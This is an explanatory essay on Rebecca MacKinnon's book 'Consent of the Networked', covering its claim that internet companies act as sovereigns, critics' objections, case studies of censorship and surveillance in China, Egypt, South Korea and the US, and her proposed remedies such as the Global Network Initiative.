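# Rebecca MacKinnon's "Consent of the Networked": its argument, its reception and its place in debates about AI

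## What does the book argue, and is it right to call companies sovereigns?

Basic Books published *Consent of the Networked: The Worldwide Struggle for Internet Freedom*, by the American journalist and campaigner Rebecca MacKinnon, at the end of January 2012. The book is about the power that companies such as Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon hold over the people who use their services to talk, organise and take part in politics. MacKinnon calls these companies "sovereigns of cyberspace" and argues that they should answer to their users much as governments came to answer to citizens.

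MacKinnon worked for CNN in China and Japan for twelve years and headed its Beijing and Tokyo bureaus. In 2004 she and the researcher Ethan Zuckerman founded Global Voices, an international network of bloggers who report on their own countries. She explained how that work led to the book in an online interview, Newcomb, Lebkowsky and MacKinnon's *Rebecca MacKinnon* (2012). Members of Global Voices soon faced censorship, surveillance and sometimes prison. She found in her research on China that the government made internet companies do much of its censoring, and she came to think that the practice was spreading worldwide. She felt that people outside the technology world took the nature of the internet as fixed, when engineers, managers and officials were constantly deciding it.

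MacKinnon finished the manuscript in August 2011, according to her *Foreword to the Paperback Edition* (2013), and the paperback followed in spring 2013 with a new afterword on the events of 2012. *Consent of the Networked* has fourteen chapters in five parts. Part one, "Disruptions", introduces consent, sovereignty and the digital commons, meaning the shared standards, free software and citizen media that anyone can build on without asking permission. Part two, "Control 2.0", covers authoritarian states, mainly China, and part three, "Democracy's Challenges", covers surveillance, censorship and copyright enforcement in democracies. Part four, "Sovereigns of Cyberspace", is about the companies, and part five, "What Is to Be Done?", proposes remedies.

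### From private services to public power

MacKinnon's argument starts with the online spaces where citizens now argue and organise. In a Slate article adapted from *Consent of the Networked* (2012), she describes a "virtual public sphere" that private companies largely shape, own and operate. These companies therefore stand between citizens and their governments.

The owners of these services make rules that no user voted on. Facebook, her main example, required everyone to use a real name, in democracies and dictatorships alike. In the tenth chapter, *Facebookistan and Googledom* (2012), MacKinnon recounts a visit to the company's headquarters. The team that policed hate and harassment there received two million reports from users in a typical week, only about a fifth of which concerned material that broke the rules. She compares the team's members to lawmakers, judge, jury and police at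 once, because they defined the offences, judged the cases and carried out the penalties. Google also required real names when it launched its social network, Google Plus, in 2011. It kept the rule despite loud protests from users and, as employees told her privately, a fierce argument inside the company.

Governments can use this power without passing a law. MacKinnon draws that lesson from Amazon's decision to drop WikiLeaks from its servers after the site released classified American cables. Citizens can challenge a statute in court, but they have much less to challenge when a company enforces its own terms of service after officials have expressed displeasure.

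MacKinnon has several doubts about the usual answer, which is that elected governments should regulate companies. At a talk at MIT, summarised in the Center for Civic Media's *Consent of the Networked*, she pointed out that companies influence elections and legislation, so regulation may not favour citizens. Laws also tend to arrive after the technology has moved on. And because national legislatures regulate global networks, Tunisians have no vote when Congress changes what Facebook or Google must do, though the change affects them. In the interview with Newcomb and colleagues, she calls this a mismatch between sovereignty and accountability. She did not want to hand the matter to the United Nations either, because she thought most states represent internet users badly.

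This leads to her thesis that people should stop arguing over whether the internet empowers them and ask how they should structure and govern it so that it supports their rights, according to the summary on the book's website, *The Book*. MacKinnon accepts that the internet mattered in the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions of 2011, but she told interviewers that it is no "automatic freedom juice" and that activists in both countries had spent a decade building networks and practising protest, much of it offline.

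### Magna Carta, Locke and the meaning of "consent"

MacKinnon turns to English history to show what better government of the internet would look like. Kings once claimed to rule by divine right. In 1215 Magna Carta put limits on the crown. In the 1640s the Levellers, a loose alliance of pamphleteers and agitators, called for abolishing the monarchy and establishing a state under common law. John Locke then argued that government is legitimate only with "the consent of the governed" and that people may overthrow rulers who betray their trust. Thomas Jefferson drew on Locke for the Declaration of Independence.

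MacKinnon places Facebook and Google at an earlier stage, that of Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that life without government is so dangerous that rational people will give up some of their freedom to a strong ruler in return for order. MacKinnon sees the same bargain in how Facebook's managers defended the real-name rule. Users lose their pseudonyms and gain protection from trolls and criminals. The managers asked for comments on policy changes but made the decisions themselves. She likens this to the web chats in which the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao congratulated his government on caring about public opinion. She demands that the companies move from Hobbes's model of government to Locke's.

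The two English precedents differ, though. Magna Carta restrained a king without making his title depend on his subjects' agreement, and Locke's doctrine of consent came more than four and a half centuries later. MacKinnon said at MIT that the internet was at "a new Magna Carta moment", which suggests that she expected limits on the companies well before anything like full consent.

*Who Really Rules?*, Pierce Stanley's review for The New Republic, describes MacKinnon's idea of consent as a negotiated relationship between people with power and the people whose rights and interests that power affects. On this view, a company would have consent as long as it respected users' rights and users had real means of putting pressure on it when it did not. MacKinnon gives little weight to the fact that every Facebook user has clicked "agree", since most people never read the terms and nobody can negotiate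 them. She does not want elections inside Facebook either.

That leaves no clear test for when consent has lapsed. Users of a social network have no equivalent of an election, in which voters can remove a government on a known date. In 2012 Berin Szoka, the founder of the think tank TechFreedom, wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* that Facebook's procedure for taking comments and votes on changes to its rules was a modest beginning of the self-government MacKinnon wanted. Facebook scrapped the votes that December. Its users had been able to vote only as long as the company allowed it, and MacKinnon objects to this kind of dependence on the ruler in the Hobbesian arrangement.

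The analogy also has historical problems. James Brown (2013), in *Machinations*, a review article on politics and technology, objects that Locke is an odd choice to support a digital commons. Property rights were among the rights Locke most wanted to defend, and his theory explains how a person may justly make common land private. Applied to the internet, it could as easily support the company that owns the servers as the people who post on them. Brown also thinks MacKinnon makes Locke more of a rebel than he was. At the MIT talk, the political journalist Micah Sifry made the simpler objection that even the United States has not fully secured the consent of the governed. MacKinnon agreed that money in American politics was a serious and worsening problem. States therefore often fail to meet the standard she sets for companies, which weakens it as a description of how governments behave but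 not as an aim.

### The case against the word "sovereign"

The fullest attack on MacKinnon's vocabulary came from Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who prefers markets to regulation. He reviewed the book for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that aims to keep politicians away from technology. Thierer praised her research and agreed with many of her proposals. But he wrote that sovereignty means supreme power, backed by force, over a group of people in a defined territory. Governments can imprison people, tax them, confiscate their property, coin money, raise armies and declare war. Companies can do none of this unless a government authorises them to. He cited the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that a political theory is worthless if it ignores the violence of the state.

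Stanley makes the same objection in nearly the same words, and adds that MacKinnon never explains how a corporation acquires sovereign authority. John Naughton, in his Observer column *Sovereigns of Cyberspace?*, reports more lightly the complaint that Mark Zuckerberg, unlike a real government, can't lock you up. But he still asks, as MacKinnon does, in what sense the founders of Amazon, Facebook and Google have their users' consent.

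Near the start of the tenth chapter, MacKinnon writes that a government's power over a person is "not in any way comparable" to that of an internet company. She thus conceded the main objection to calling companies sovereigns before anyone raised it. But Brown noticed that she makes the comparison anyway fourteen pages later, when she describes Facebook and Google as Hobbesian rulers in need of a Lockean overhaul. He is right that the two passages are in tension.

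The Slate article offers a way to reconcile them. In it, MacKinnon describes "a new layer of sovereignty" lying on top of and across the sovereignty of governments. Thierer would not accept the phrase, because he defines sovereignty as supreme, which rules out layers. MacKinnon uses the word for something weaker, a power to make rules for a population and enforce them. Facebook has that power, and it even loosely meets part of Thierer's own test. The law professor Anupam Chander (2012), in an article also called *Facebookistan*, finds "a kind of a taxing power" in the share that Facebook took of revenue from commerce on its site, though the businesses that paid had chosen to trade there. But Chander also found that Facebook had changed some policies under pressure from governments while resisting others. A company that bargains with states and sometimes gives way is not supreme in Thierer's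 sense.

Calling companies sovereigns therefore overstates their power, and this matters to MacKinnon's argument. Locke thought rulers needed consent because they could use force on their subjects. If companies can't use force, MacKinnon needs another reason why clicking "agree" is not enough. She has one, although the talk of sovereigns tends to obscure it. People now depend on these services to defend their rights against actual governments, and the companies control who can learn their identities, what information they can get and whom they can share it with. This dependence is a good reason to demand accountability, even though it does not make Facebook a state.

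#### Can users leave?

Thierer's second objection is that people can leave Facebook at any time, or never join, but cannot resign from a state. MacKinnon grants that closing an account is far easier than emigrating from China, but replies that some people lose much more than others by leaving. An activist has to go where the public is, as an organiser of the Egyptian protests told her, and in 2010 the public was on Facebook.

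MacKinnon opens her tenth chapter with the Hong Kong scholar Lokman Tsui's comparison of Facebook with an authoritarian government. Tsui deleted his account in May 2010 and returned about a year later. He had kept his close friends but lost touch with looser acquaintances, and his leaving had changed nothing at the company. Also in May 2010, 38,146 people, about one user in ten thousand, pledged to leave together on "Quit Facebook Day". Facebook grew from 400 million to 500 million users that year.

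Thierer could take these figures as proof that nearly everyone was content. Locke might have agreed with him, since he held that anyone who lives under a government and enjoys its protection tacitly consents to it. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice to leave his country. Most Facebook users were much freer to leave than Hume's peasant, but the Egyptian organisers were closer to his position. Thierer's objection therefore holds for casual users but not for political ones, who are MacKinnon's main concern. Her evidence also suggests that complaining worked better than leaving. After campaign groups lobbied Facebook, it added encryption and security settings, and in mid-2011 it introduced an appeals process for people whose accounts it had shut down.

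#### Is private control of speech new?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, accepts more of the book than Thierer does and questions a different part of it. In his review for the Internet Governance Project, he notes that public speech in free societies has almost always relied on private intermediaries such as newspapers, lecture hall owners and telephone companies. He doubts that the problem with company executives is that they are unelected, because liberal constitutions generally forbid even elected officials to suppress speech. When the state keeps out, private owners will set the rules instead.

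This is a better objection than the one about prisons, because it concerns whether it is wrong for companies to govern speech, not whether they do. MacKinnon's chapter contains part of an answer. A newspaper decided what appeared in its own pages, and a rejected writer could try another. No newspaper had the reach of Facebook, whose rules covered 700 million people in many countries by mid-2011 and extended to private matters such as the name a person goes by among friends. But Mueller's point about elections still holds. Facebook's users might well have voted to keep the real-name rule that endangered dissidents, and MacKinnon, who rejects such elections, seems to see this.

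#### Does the label entrench the companies?

Thierer also warns that calling a company a sovereign may help make it one. He argues that communications regulators have often protected the "utilities" they set out to control, and that special rules for Facebook could entrench it as the standard choice and keep out rivals. Governments would also find a recognised sovereign a convenient tool for policing users.

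Thierer's warning is sound about regulation but fits the book poorly. MacKinnon does not propose that the law classify anyone as a sovereign. Thierer was alarmed by her reference to the companies' "social if not legal license to operate", which he took to imply that they exist by permission of the state. The phrase can also mean a social licence as opposed to a legal one, which would fit her strong trust in public pressure. She also reports with evident sympathy the hope that competition from Google Plus would force every network to improve, and she notes that Google let users take their data with them when they left. The two agree almost completely about the state's use of companies as deputies, and Thierer calls her treatment of it one of the best portions of the book. He is more convincing when he says that she never explains which regulation she would accept. She supported privacy rules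 and net neutrality but distrusted laws on copyright and child safety, and she offers no clear principle for telling them apart.

#### Did the giants fall?

Thierer's last objection was that leading technology companies are quickly displaced, while real sovereigns usually reign for decades or centuries. Ten years earlier, he wrote, MacKinnon might have called AOL a sovereign of cyberspace, and five years earlier she might have worried about "MySpace-istan".

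Some of the services in MacKinnon's account did disappear. Google closed Orkut, which she had shown as Brazil's leading social network, in 2014, and shut Google Plus to consumers in 2019. Yahoo shrank to a minor company. But the firms at the centre of her argument remain powerful. In December 2026 Google still dominates web search, Apple and Google supply the software on nearly all the world's smartphones, Amazon leads in cloud computing, and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, runs the largest group of social networks. Zuckerberg has run Facebook for 22 years, compared with the almost thirty that Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian president whose fall MacKinnon describes, spent in power.

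AOL and MySpace were thus a poor guide to what came next. Zeynep Tufekci's *As the Pirates Become CEOs* describes how a small number of platforms funded by advertising increasingly replaced the decentralised early internet. The long life of these companies weakens Thierer's claim that markets would discipline them by replacing them, though it does not make them sovereign in his sense, since Meta still cannot imprison anyone. New rivals appeared, but Facebook bought two of the most important, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, so people who moved to either one were still using a service Facebook owned.

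## What evidence does the book give, and how has it held up?

MacKinnon supports her argument with case studies, several of which she had researched or campaigned on herself. In some, a company harmed its users by its own decision, while in others it carried out a government's wishes. Her claim that companies rule their users depends on the first kind, because when a company obeys a state, the state is ruling. Thierer could accept every case of the second kind and still object to the word "sovereign".

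### Facebook, Google and Apple acting alone

Egyptian police killed a young man named Khaled Said in Alexandria in June 2010. His family believed the police killed him because he planned to post a video that incriminated them. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, and other activists used false names to set up a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", where they organised protests against torture. One protest in Alexandria drew more than 8,000 people. The page vanished in November, the day before a long-planned Friday protest. MacKinnon recounts in her tenth chapter that Facebook staff told the page's creators they had broken the rule requiring administrators to use their real identities.

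Nothing in her account suggests that the Egyptian government asked for the removal. The organisers had no formal appeal either. They happened to know people in Silicon Valley and in human rights groups, who contacted Facebook executives, and the company restored the page in less than 24 hours. It did so only after Nadine Wahab, an Egyptian living in Washington, took over the page and verified her identity. (The Center for Civic Media's notes on MacKinnon's MIT talk, *Consent of the Networked*, put these events in the summer of 2012, more than a year after Mubarak's fall. The page disappeared on Thanksgiving Day 2010.)

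This is her best evidence that a company can govern political activity by itself. The removal did little lasting damage, and Ghonim later praised Zuckerberg for creating a great tool for freedom. But the organisers had good reason to hide their names. A week after the removal, a military tribunal sentenced Ahmed Hassan Bassyouni to six months in prison for a Facebook page he had run under his own name, which gave advice on joining the Egyptian army.

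Facebook also enforced its rules unevenly. In June 2010 it disabled "Boycott BP", a page with more than 800,000 members that protested against BP's oil spill, and restored it two weeks later, after CNN and others reported the removal. *If Netizens United*, a review in the Toronto Review of Books, attributes the removal to the creator's use of an alias, but MacKinnon quotes Facebook's explanation that its automated systems had made a mistake. The Chinese journalist Zhao Jing lost his account because he used his pen name, Michael Anti. In her review for China Beat, *Consent of the Networked* (2012), Anne Henochowicz noted that Facebook let Zuckerberg's dog keep its account.

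Facebook's change to its privacy settings in December 2009 put people at risk without removing any content. In *Privacy and Facebook* (2012), an extract from the ninth chapter, MacKinnon recalls that the company had encouraged Iran's opposition Green Movement to use the site after the June 2009 election. More than 400 volunteers helped translate it into Farsi. Then, on 9 December, Facebook abruptly changed the settings. Names, profile photographs, favourite causes and lists of friends became public, according to WNYC Studios' *Life in Facebookistan*, and users won back only some of their privacy after an outcry. Stanford CIS's *Signing Online Increasingly Means Signing Away your Privacy* tells of Hamid, an Iranian-American in California who had replaced his photograph with an opposition symbol. He thought only his friends could see it, until he received an anonymous message in Farsi warning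 that "we will come after you".

It is harder to establish how much harm Facebook's new settings did, because Iran was already monitoring its critics online. Six days before the settings changed, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran was pursuing critics abroad, some of them over Facebook posts. MacKinnon lists the report in her bibliography.

Google made a similar mistake in February 2010 when it launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Buzz automatically made users follow the people they emailed most and made those lists public by default. A blogger calling herself Harriet J, whose furious post is also in the bibliography, found that Buzz had connected her with her abusive former husband. Google apologised and changed the defaults within days, and closed Buzz the following year.

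Users had no say in either decision, but they had more recourse than MacKinnon's doubts about regulation would suggest. The US Federal Trade Commission charged both companies with deceiving their users. Google settled over Buzz in 2011, Facebook settled over its privacy changes soon afterwards, and each accepted twenty years of outside audits. The settlements came too late to help Iranians whose lists of friends had been public in December 2009. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken its earlier agreement.

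According to the publisher's description on Bookmate, an e-book service, Apple removed politically controversial apps from its App Store both at the request of governments and for its own commercial reasons. Most of the incidents in MacKinnon's sources are of the commercial kind. Apple rejected an app by the political cartoonist Mark Fiore because it ridiculed public figures, and accepted it only after he won a Pulitzer Prize in 2010. It also rejected magazine apps that contained nudity. In March 2011 it withdrew an app by Exodus International, a Christian group that tried to make gay people heterosexual, after a public campaign against it. *Exodus International* (2018), a scholarly chapter on that dispute, argues that every choice available to Apple was political.

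The Toronto Review of Books reviewer objects that people who dislike Apple's selection can find what they want in a web browser or buy an Android phone. That is a fair answer about cartoons. The reviewer makes an exception for people in China, where the authorities also censor the web.

### Companies as censors in China

In a book extract published in Canada's National Post, MacKinnon (2012) describes two layers of censorship ordered by the Chinese state. The outer layer, the "great firewall", stops people in China from opening foreign websites. The Chinese internet connects to the rest of the world through only eight gateways, where routers block long lists of addresses and keywords. Researchers estimated that about one per cent of China's 500 million users got around the firewall.

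The inner layer consists of the companies that run websites inside China. The law makes them responsible for what their users post, which lawyers call intermediary liability. They must find and delete forbidden material, and the government can fine them, suspend them or take away their licences if they fail. In 2009 MacKinnon watched the head of Baidu, the leading search engine, and executives from 19 other companies receive a "China Internet Self-Discipline Award". A senior propaganda official later boasted that China had removed 350 million pieces of "harmful content" in a year.

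In 2008 MacKinnon tested Chinese censorship herself by trying to post politically sensitive texts, including an article about the parents of students killed in Tiananmen Square, on fifteen Chinese blog services. Her conference paper *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (2010) reports the results. Sometimes the software refused a text, sometimes it held the text for a moderator, and sometimes the post went up and disappeared within hours. The services also differed in what they censored. The results should have been more alike if officials had dictated every deletion, so the companies were evidently using some judgement of their own under threat of punishment. A blogger whose post disappeared could do little except try another service.

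The evidence on Chinese censorship is some of the firmest in the book, because leaked documents support it. In 2009 a Baidu employee released the company's internal lists of topics and words to censor. The Carnegie Council's reviewer called the China chapter "a must-read".

MacKinnon calls the wider system "networked authoritarianism". One party stays in control, yet people argue fiercely online about the country's problems, officials follow the argument, and complaints sometimes change a policy. The average person feels much freer than before. But nobody has guaranteed rights, the courts serve the party, and the state jails those it considers too much of a threat. It only has to watch and censor enough people to prevent an organised opposition. MacKinnon draws on the political scientist Yongnian Zheng, who found that online campaigns could succeed when they asked for a change of policy,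 but that the state crushed those that challenged one-party rule. The party could even benefit from successful complaints, because it learned from them where people were unhappy.

MacKinnon's account of China has held up well as a forecast. The Communist Party still governs in 2026, although the columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote in 2005 that its leaders were digging its grave by giving people broadband. Her account describes the China of 2010 better than later China, because the room for argument shrank. Henochowicz recalls that Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, helped force the government to answer for a train crash in 2011. By March 2012, Weibo and its main rivals were phasing in real-name registration.

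Yahoo's part in the jailing of Shi Tao is the book's most serious case involving an American company. In 2004 Shi, a journalist, used his Yahoo account to tell an overseas website what instructions Chinese reporters had received before the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. At the request of Beijing's state security bureau, Yahoo handed over his login times, IP addresses and relevant emails. Shi had no chance to contest the request. A court sentenced him to ten years, and he left prison in 2013. Yahoo's Beijing staff also gave police information about the activist Wang Xiaoning and at least two others. Shi's and Wang's families sued Yahoo in the United States, and the company settled in 2007.

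Yahoo did terrible harm here, but it did so as an informer for a state. Its own decisive choice came earlier, when it went into business in China and stored user data there. MacKinnon warns that companies that do this can easily become accomplices, because Chinese law treats political dissent as a crime.

Google tried both obeying and refusing China's censorship demands. Before 2006 it ran its Chinese search from abroad, and Chinese network engineers blocked sensitive searches. It then launched Google.cn inside the country and agreed to leave out websites the government had blacklisted. In January 2010, after hackers attacked the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, Google announced that it was reconsidering its business in China. In March it moved the search engine to Hong Kong. The government ordered Chinese websites to delete anything that supported Google or asked it to stay.

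The affair is poor evidence for a sovereign "Googledom". Google could refuse to censor its results only by giving up the Chinese market, and Chinese users could choose only between censored results and blocked pages. Companies had more success when they refused together. In 2009 a Chinese ministry required filtering software called Green Dam on every new computer, but made the software optional after the whole American computer industry objected and the US government protested.

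MacKinnon's concern about Apple in China has become more pressing, although Apple acts there on the state's behalf. One of her sources, CIO's *Apple censors Dalai Lama iPhone apps in China*, found that apps about the Dalai Lama and the exiled Uighur leader Rebiya Kadeer did not appear in the Chinese App Store. The developer of the Kadeer app had submitted it for every country. Missing apps are weaker evidence of state censorship than government orders, which came later. In 2024 China's internet regulator told Apple to remove WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, as IAPP's *China orders removal of messaging apps from Apple store* reported. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 3,257 apps missing from the Chinese store, 964 of them on politically sensitive subjects, and judged that Apple had probably censored many of them for Beijing. In November 2025 Apple removed the gay dating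 apps Blued and Finka from its Chinese store on the regulator's orders.

### South Korea's real-name law and the WikiLeaks boycott

South Korea's elected parliament passed a law much like the real-name rule in Facebook's terms of service. It required websites with more than 100,000 visitors a day to collect their users' real names, addresses and national identity numbers. Supporters wanted to curb online harassment. In 2009 the authorities arrested Park Dae-sung, who had criticised the government's economic policies under a pseudonym, for "spreading false information to harm the public interest".

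Reviewers have got parts of this story wrong. Prosecutors charged Park under a telecommunications law, though Thierer's review for the Technology Liberation Front says he was jailed under the real-name law. The real-name rules made him easy to find. A court acquitted him in April 2009, and the Constitutional Court struck down the offence the next year. The Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rules in August 2012, but Thierer and Henochowicz both date their end to mid-2011. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from a Korean web portal, and the government then announced that it would drop the rules.

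MacKinnon uses Park's case to warn against laws that ban anonymity, and the case supports her warning. It also supports her point that a statute is easier to challenge than a company's terms of service, since Koreans challenged their real-name law in the Constitutional Court and won. Facebook's real-name policy was harder to change. In her *Afterword to the Paperback Edition* (2013), MacKinnon reports that a data protection commissioner in northern Germany ruled against the policy in December 2012. Within months, a German court suspended the commissioner's order because it held that Irish law applied. Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site in 2009 to avoid collecting names, but two years later it required real names on Google Plus.

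The boycott of WikiLeaks in late 2010 is harder to classify. PayPal and several credit card companies joined Amazon in dropping the site, according to Fortune's *Apple deletes WikiLeaks app* (2010). Brewster, in *WikiLeaks app pulled from Apple store*, adds that Bank of America stopped processing payments to WikiLeaks. No court had ordered the companies to act. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted Amazon, which replied that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. A PayPal executive pointed to a State Department letter calling the leaks illegal, though the department had sent that letter to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal.

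The companies still had a choice. Twitter, for example, won permission to tell the users concerned when American prosecutors demanded data on WikiLeaks supporters. MacKinnon had mixed feelings about WikiLeaks, since the State Department had to warn and relocate people whom the cables put in danger. She objected to the lack of due process, and the boycott supports her objection. WikiLeaks eventually found a remedy in Iceland, where in 2013 the supreme court ordered Visa's local partner to reopen donations.

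### American surveillance through private networks

After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted Americans' communications without warrants, with the help of telephone companies. The New York Times disclosed this in 2005, and customers sued the companies. In 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave the companies immunity and removed the customers' main recourse.

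MacKinnon later corrected her account. In the first edition she wrote that the act protects companies when they comply with illegal requests, and that illegal surveillance had been the result. This reversed cause and effect, because the wiretapping came before the law. In the paperback's *Errata* she wrote instead that the act granted the companies immunity after they had complied, which left Americans with little recourse.

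MacKinnon also revised a passage on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval and to forbid recipients from disclosing the demand. In the hardback, she wrote that a federal court "finally" overturned the ban on disclosure in 2009. According to the corrected text, an earlier ruling had already led Congress to let recipients challenge both the demands and the gag orders, and an appeals court found fault with the amended law in 2008. The hardback therefore understated how much legal recourse recipients had and how early they had it.

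A third correction concerns Barack Obama. MacKinnon originally wrote that he promised as a candidate to overturn the FISA Amendments Act and changed his mind as president. In the paperback, she writes that he changed course before the election by voting to extend the act. This is still slightly wrong, since Congress first passed the act in July 2008 and Obama voted for it then. The mistakes in this chapter about accountability don't undermine her main point, but most of them made American law look harsher than it was.

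The afterword, which MacKinnon wrote in December 2012, has better data. Government requests to Google for user data rose 67 per cent, from 12,539 in the second half of 2009 to 20,938 in the first half of 2012, and the number of governments making them rose from 21 to 31. MacKinnon infers that surveillance through company networks was growing in both democracies and dictatorships. She is probably right, although some of the increase may reflect Google's own growth.

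Google's responses to these requests are better evidence for her argument. In the first half of 2012, it complied with 90 per cent of the 7,969 American requests, 35 per cent of the 423 from South Korea and none of the 112 from Turkey. Its lawyers' decisions could determine whether the police identified someone.

Mobile phone carriers received far more requests. When Congressman Ed Markey questioned nine American carriers, they reported 1.3 million requests from law enforcement in 2011. Some were for "tower dumps", which reveal every phone that connected to a tower during a given period, so the number of people affected may have been much higher. Carriers, too, had some freedom to refuse. New York police routinely demanded the call records of stolen phones, and Sprint Nextel was the only carrier in the city that insisted on the owner's written consent.

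In June 2013, soon after the paperback appeared, newspapers began publishing documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents disclosed a secret court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day, and PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and other companies. MacKinnon then posted part of her afterword online, under the title *Confronting surveillance*, and wrote that the news had "unfortunately" vindicated it. The afterword had argued that surveillance already entrenched in the United States and other democracies would be harder to fight than any new bill or treaty. It had also called on governments to make sure their laws did not stop companies from disclosing what officials asked of them.

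The documents supported her claims about both the entrenchment and the secrecy. However, she had not foreseen the particular programmes, and her evidence did not cover them. PRISM rested on section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The sentences she corrected in the paperback deal only with the act's immunity for companies. Google's counts, her best evidence of a rising trend, left out the secret orders because the law forbade the company to report them. The government let companies publish figures for these orders, in broad ranges, from January 2014.

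## What did the book propose, and how was it received?

MacKinnon relies mainly on organised pressure from users and gives the law a smaller part. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that at Columbia University in 2012 she used the name "Magna Carta" for the stage of political development that consent of the networked had reached. She did not draft such a charter for the internet. She came closest to proposing a clause at MIT, where she listed the digital commons among the rights the charter should protect, according to the Center for Civic Media's notes, *Consent of the Networked*. She told the same audience that nobody could yet draw the "org chart" of the internet's future and that they should expect a messy period.

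### Bargaining, disclosure, tools and law

In the last chapter, MacKinnon asks users to organise, lobby and bargain collectively with the companies they depend on, so that a company's terms of service, design choices or entry into a new market are less likely to put people at risk. Thierer quotes the passage in his review for the Technology Liberation Front. Her models are the labour and environmental movements. She told Newcomb and colleagues that companies had far less reason to care about the environment fifty years earlier, and that protesters, consumers and shareholders had changed this.

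Her example in that interview was our-policy.org, a European campaign to change Facebook's privacy policy. The campaign soon showed how little bargaining power users had. Its supporters posted enough comments to force a vote under Facebook's own rules, and in June 2012 about 87 per cent of the 342,000 people who voted rejected the company's changes. But Facebook had promised to obey the result only if 30 per cent of its users, some 270 million people, took part, so it adopted the changes anyway. A trade union could have responded with a strike, but Facebook's users could only leave, which few were willing to do.

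Fewer than one user in 2,500 voted, a turnout that is also relevant to MacKinnon's rejection of elections inside companies. Her remarks at MIT suggest why she rejects them. She said that people should work out how to turn a company's self-interest towards good rather than ask whether its leaders are principled. In her view, a founder's values are a matter of luck, and companies listed on the stock market chase quarterly profits. Choosing different managers would not change those incentives.

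Her demand for transparency is more concrete. She wants every internet and telecommunications company to publish, country by country, how often governments ask it to remove content or hand over data. In the paperback afterword to *Consent of the Networked*, MacKinnon argues that a market can punish bad behaviour only if customers and investors know about it. She was replying to The Economist, which had argued that competition between Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon would keep them from abusing their users. In 2012, Twitter, LinkedIn, Dropbox and the small internet provider Sonic.net followed Google in publishing such reports, but no telecommunications company did. The practice spread quickly after the Snowden disclosures, with Facebook and Apple publishing their first reports in 2013 and Verizon and AT&T in early 2014. However, counts of government demands do not help people whose accounts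 a company closes under its own rules, as Facebook did in Egypt.

MacKinnon also wants to expand the "technical commons", the shared tools for getting around censorship, hiding one's identity, protecting personal data and moving it between services. Thierer liked all of this. In the afterword, MacKinnon admits that such tools will never be enough on their own, because most people do not think of themselves as activists until they are in trouble.

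MacKinnon accepts regulation if it rests on "solid data and research" and if legislators consult both the people the problem affects and the people their solution would affect. She had doubts about the Global Online Freedom Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2006 to penalise American companies that helped repressive governments censor or spy. According to Thierer, she objected that the problems were changing too fast for the bill to keep up, and that a single set of rules could not suit so many kinds of business, country and law.

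### The Global Network Initiative

MacKinnon preferred a voluntary body with outside inspection, and she describes one, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in the chapter "Trust, but Verify". The GNI began in 2008, after Congress had questioned Yahoo, Google and Microsoft about their conduct in China. MacKinnon was recommending an organisation that she had helped to found and whose board she sat on.

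A company that joins commits itself to principles on free expression and privacy. It must carry out human rights impact assessments, which study how its products or a new market could endanger users' rights, and discuss the risks with human rights groups, socially responsible investors and academics. Its compliance is then checked in three phases. The company first reports on itself, then independent assessors examine whether it has suitable policies and procedures, and finally they examine how it has handled particular cases. The board decides whether the company has passed. MacKinnon calls some of the board's members "tough customers", including Human Rights Watch, Human Rights First and the investment firms Calvert and Domini, which often challenge companies over human rights.

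By the end of 2012, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had passed the review of their policies. The assessors found that staff had the knowledge and support to recognise and reduce human rights risks. This was a modest result, since nobody had yet checked how the companies responded to government demands. The review of actual cases followed in 2013, and the board found all three companies compliant in January 2014, though assessors could not verify anything the law barred the companies from revealing. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, had resigned from the GNI because the Snowden documents had convinced it that secrecy orders kept the companies from telling other members what they did for the American government.

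Another weakness was that few companies had joined. Thierer pointed out in January 2012 that the three founders were the only large companies to have signed. By May, MacKinnon could list the filtering-software company Websense and the small firm Evoca as new full members, and Facebook and the domain-name company Afilias as observers. Apple, Amazon and Twitter had not joined. Facebook became a full member in 2013.

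A reader who commented on Mueller's review for the Internet Governance Project objected that nobody had elected MacKinnon or her colleagues at the GNI either. The objection is fair, because the board includes groups that defend users, but users do not choose these groups and cannot remove them. The GNI therefore gives users valuable independent scrutiny of companies, but no way to grant or withhold consent.

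### The prize and the reviews

*Consent of the Networked* won the 2013 Goldsmith Book Prize in the trade category, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Shorenstein Center announces Goldsmith Book Prizes*. Harvard's Shorenstein Center awards the prize to the year's best books on media, politics and public policy. The center had given MacKinnon a fellowship in 2004.

Reviewers praised *Consent of the Networked*, though the newspaper comments here come from extracts on the publisher's page, which are chosen to sell the book. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer found MacKinnon more balanced than writers who treat almost any state control of the internet as tyranny, and called the book "an excellent survey of the Internet's major fault lines". L. Gordon Crovitz, a columnist at the same paper, liked her account of how the internet grew up outside multinational organisations. The Guardian called the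 book timely and scholarly, and singled out her point that Facebook and Google provide corporate spaces, not public ones. The Observer praised her thorough research. Elsewhere, Mother Jones welcomed a sober answer to Silicon Valley's talk of liberation and thought everyone who cares about the web should read the book. Cory Doctorow, reviewing it for Boing Boing, admired the way she tied her theory to real events.

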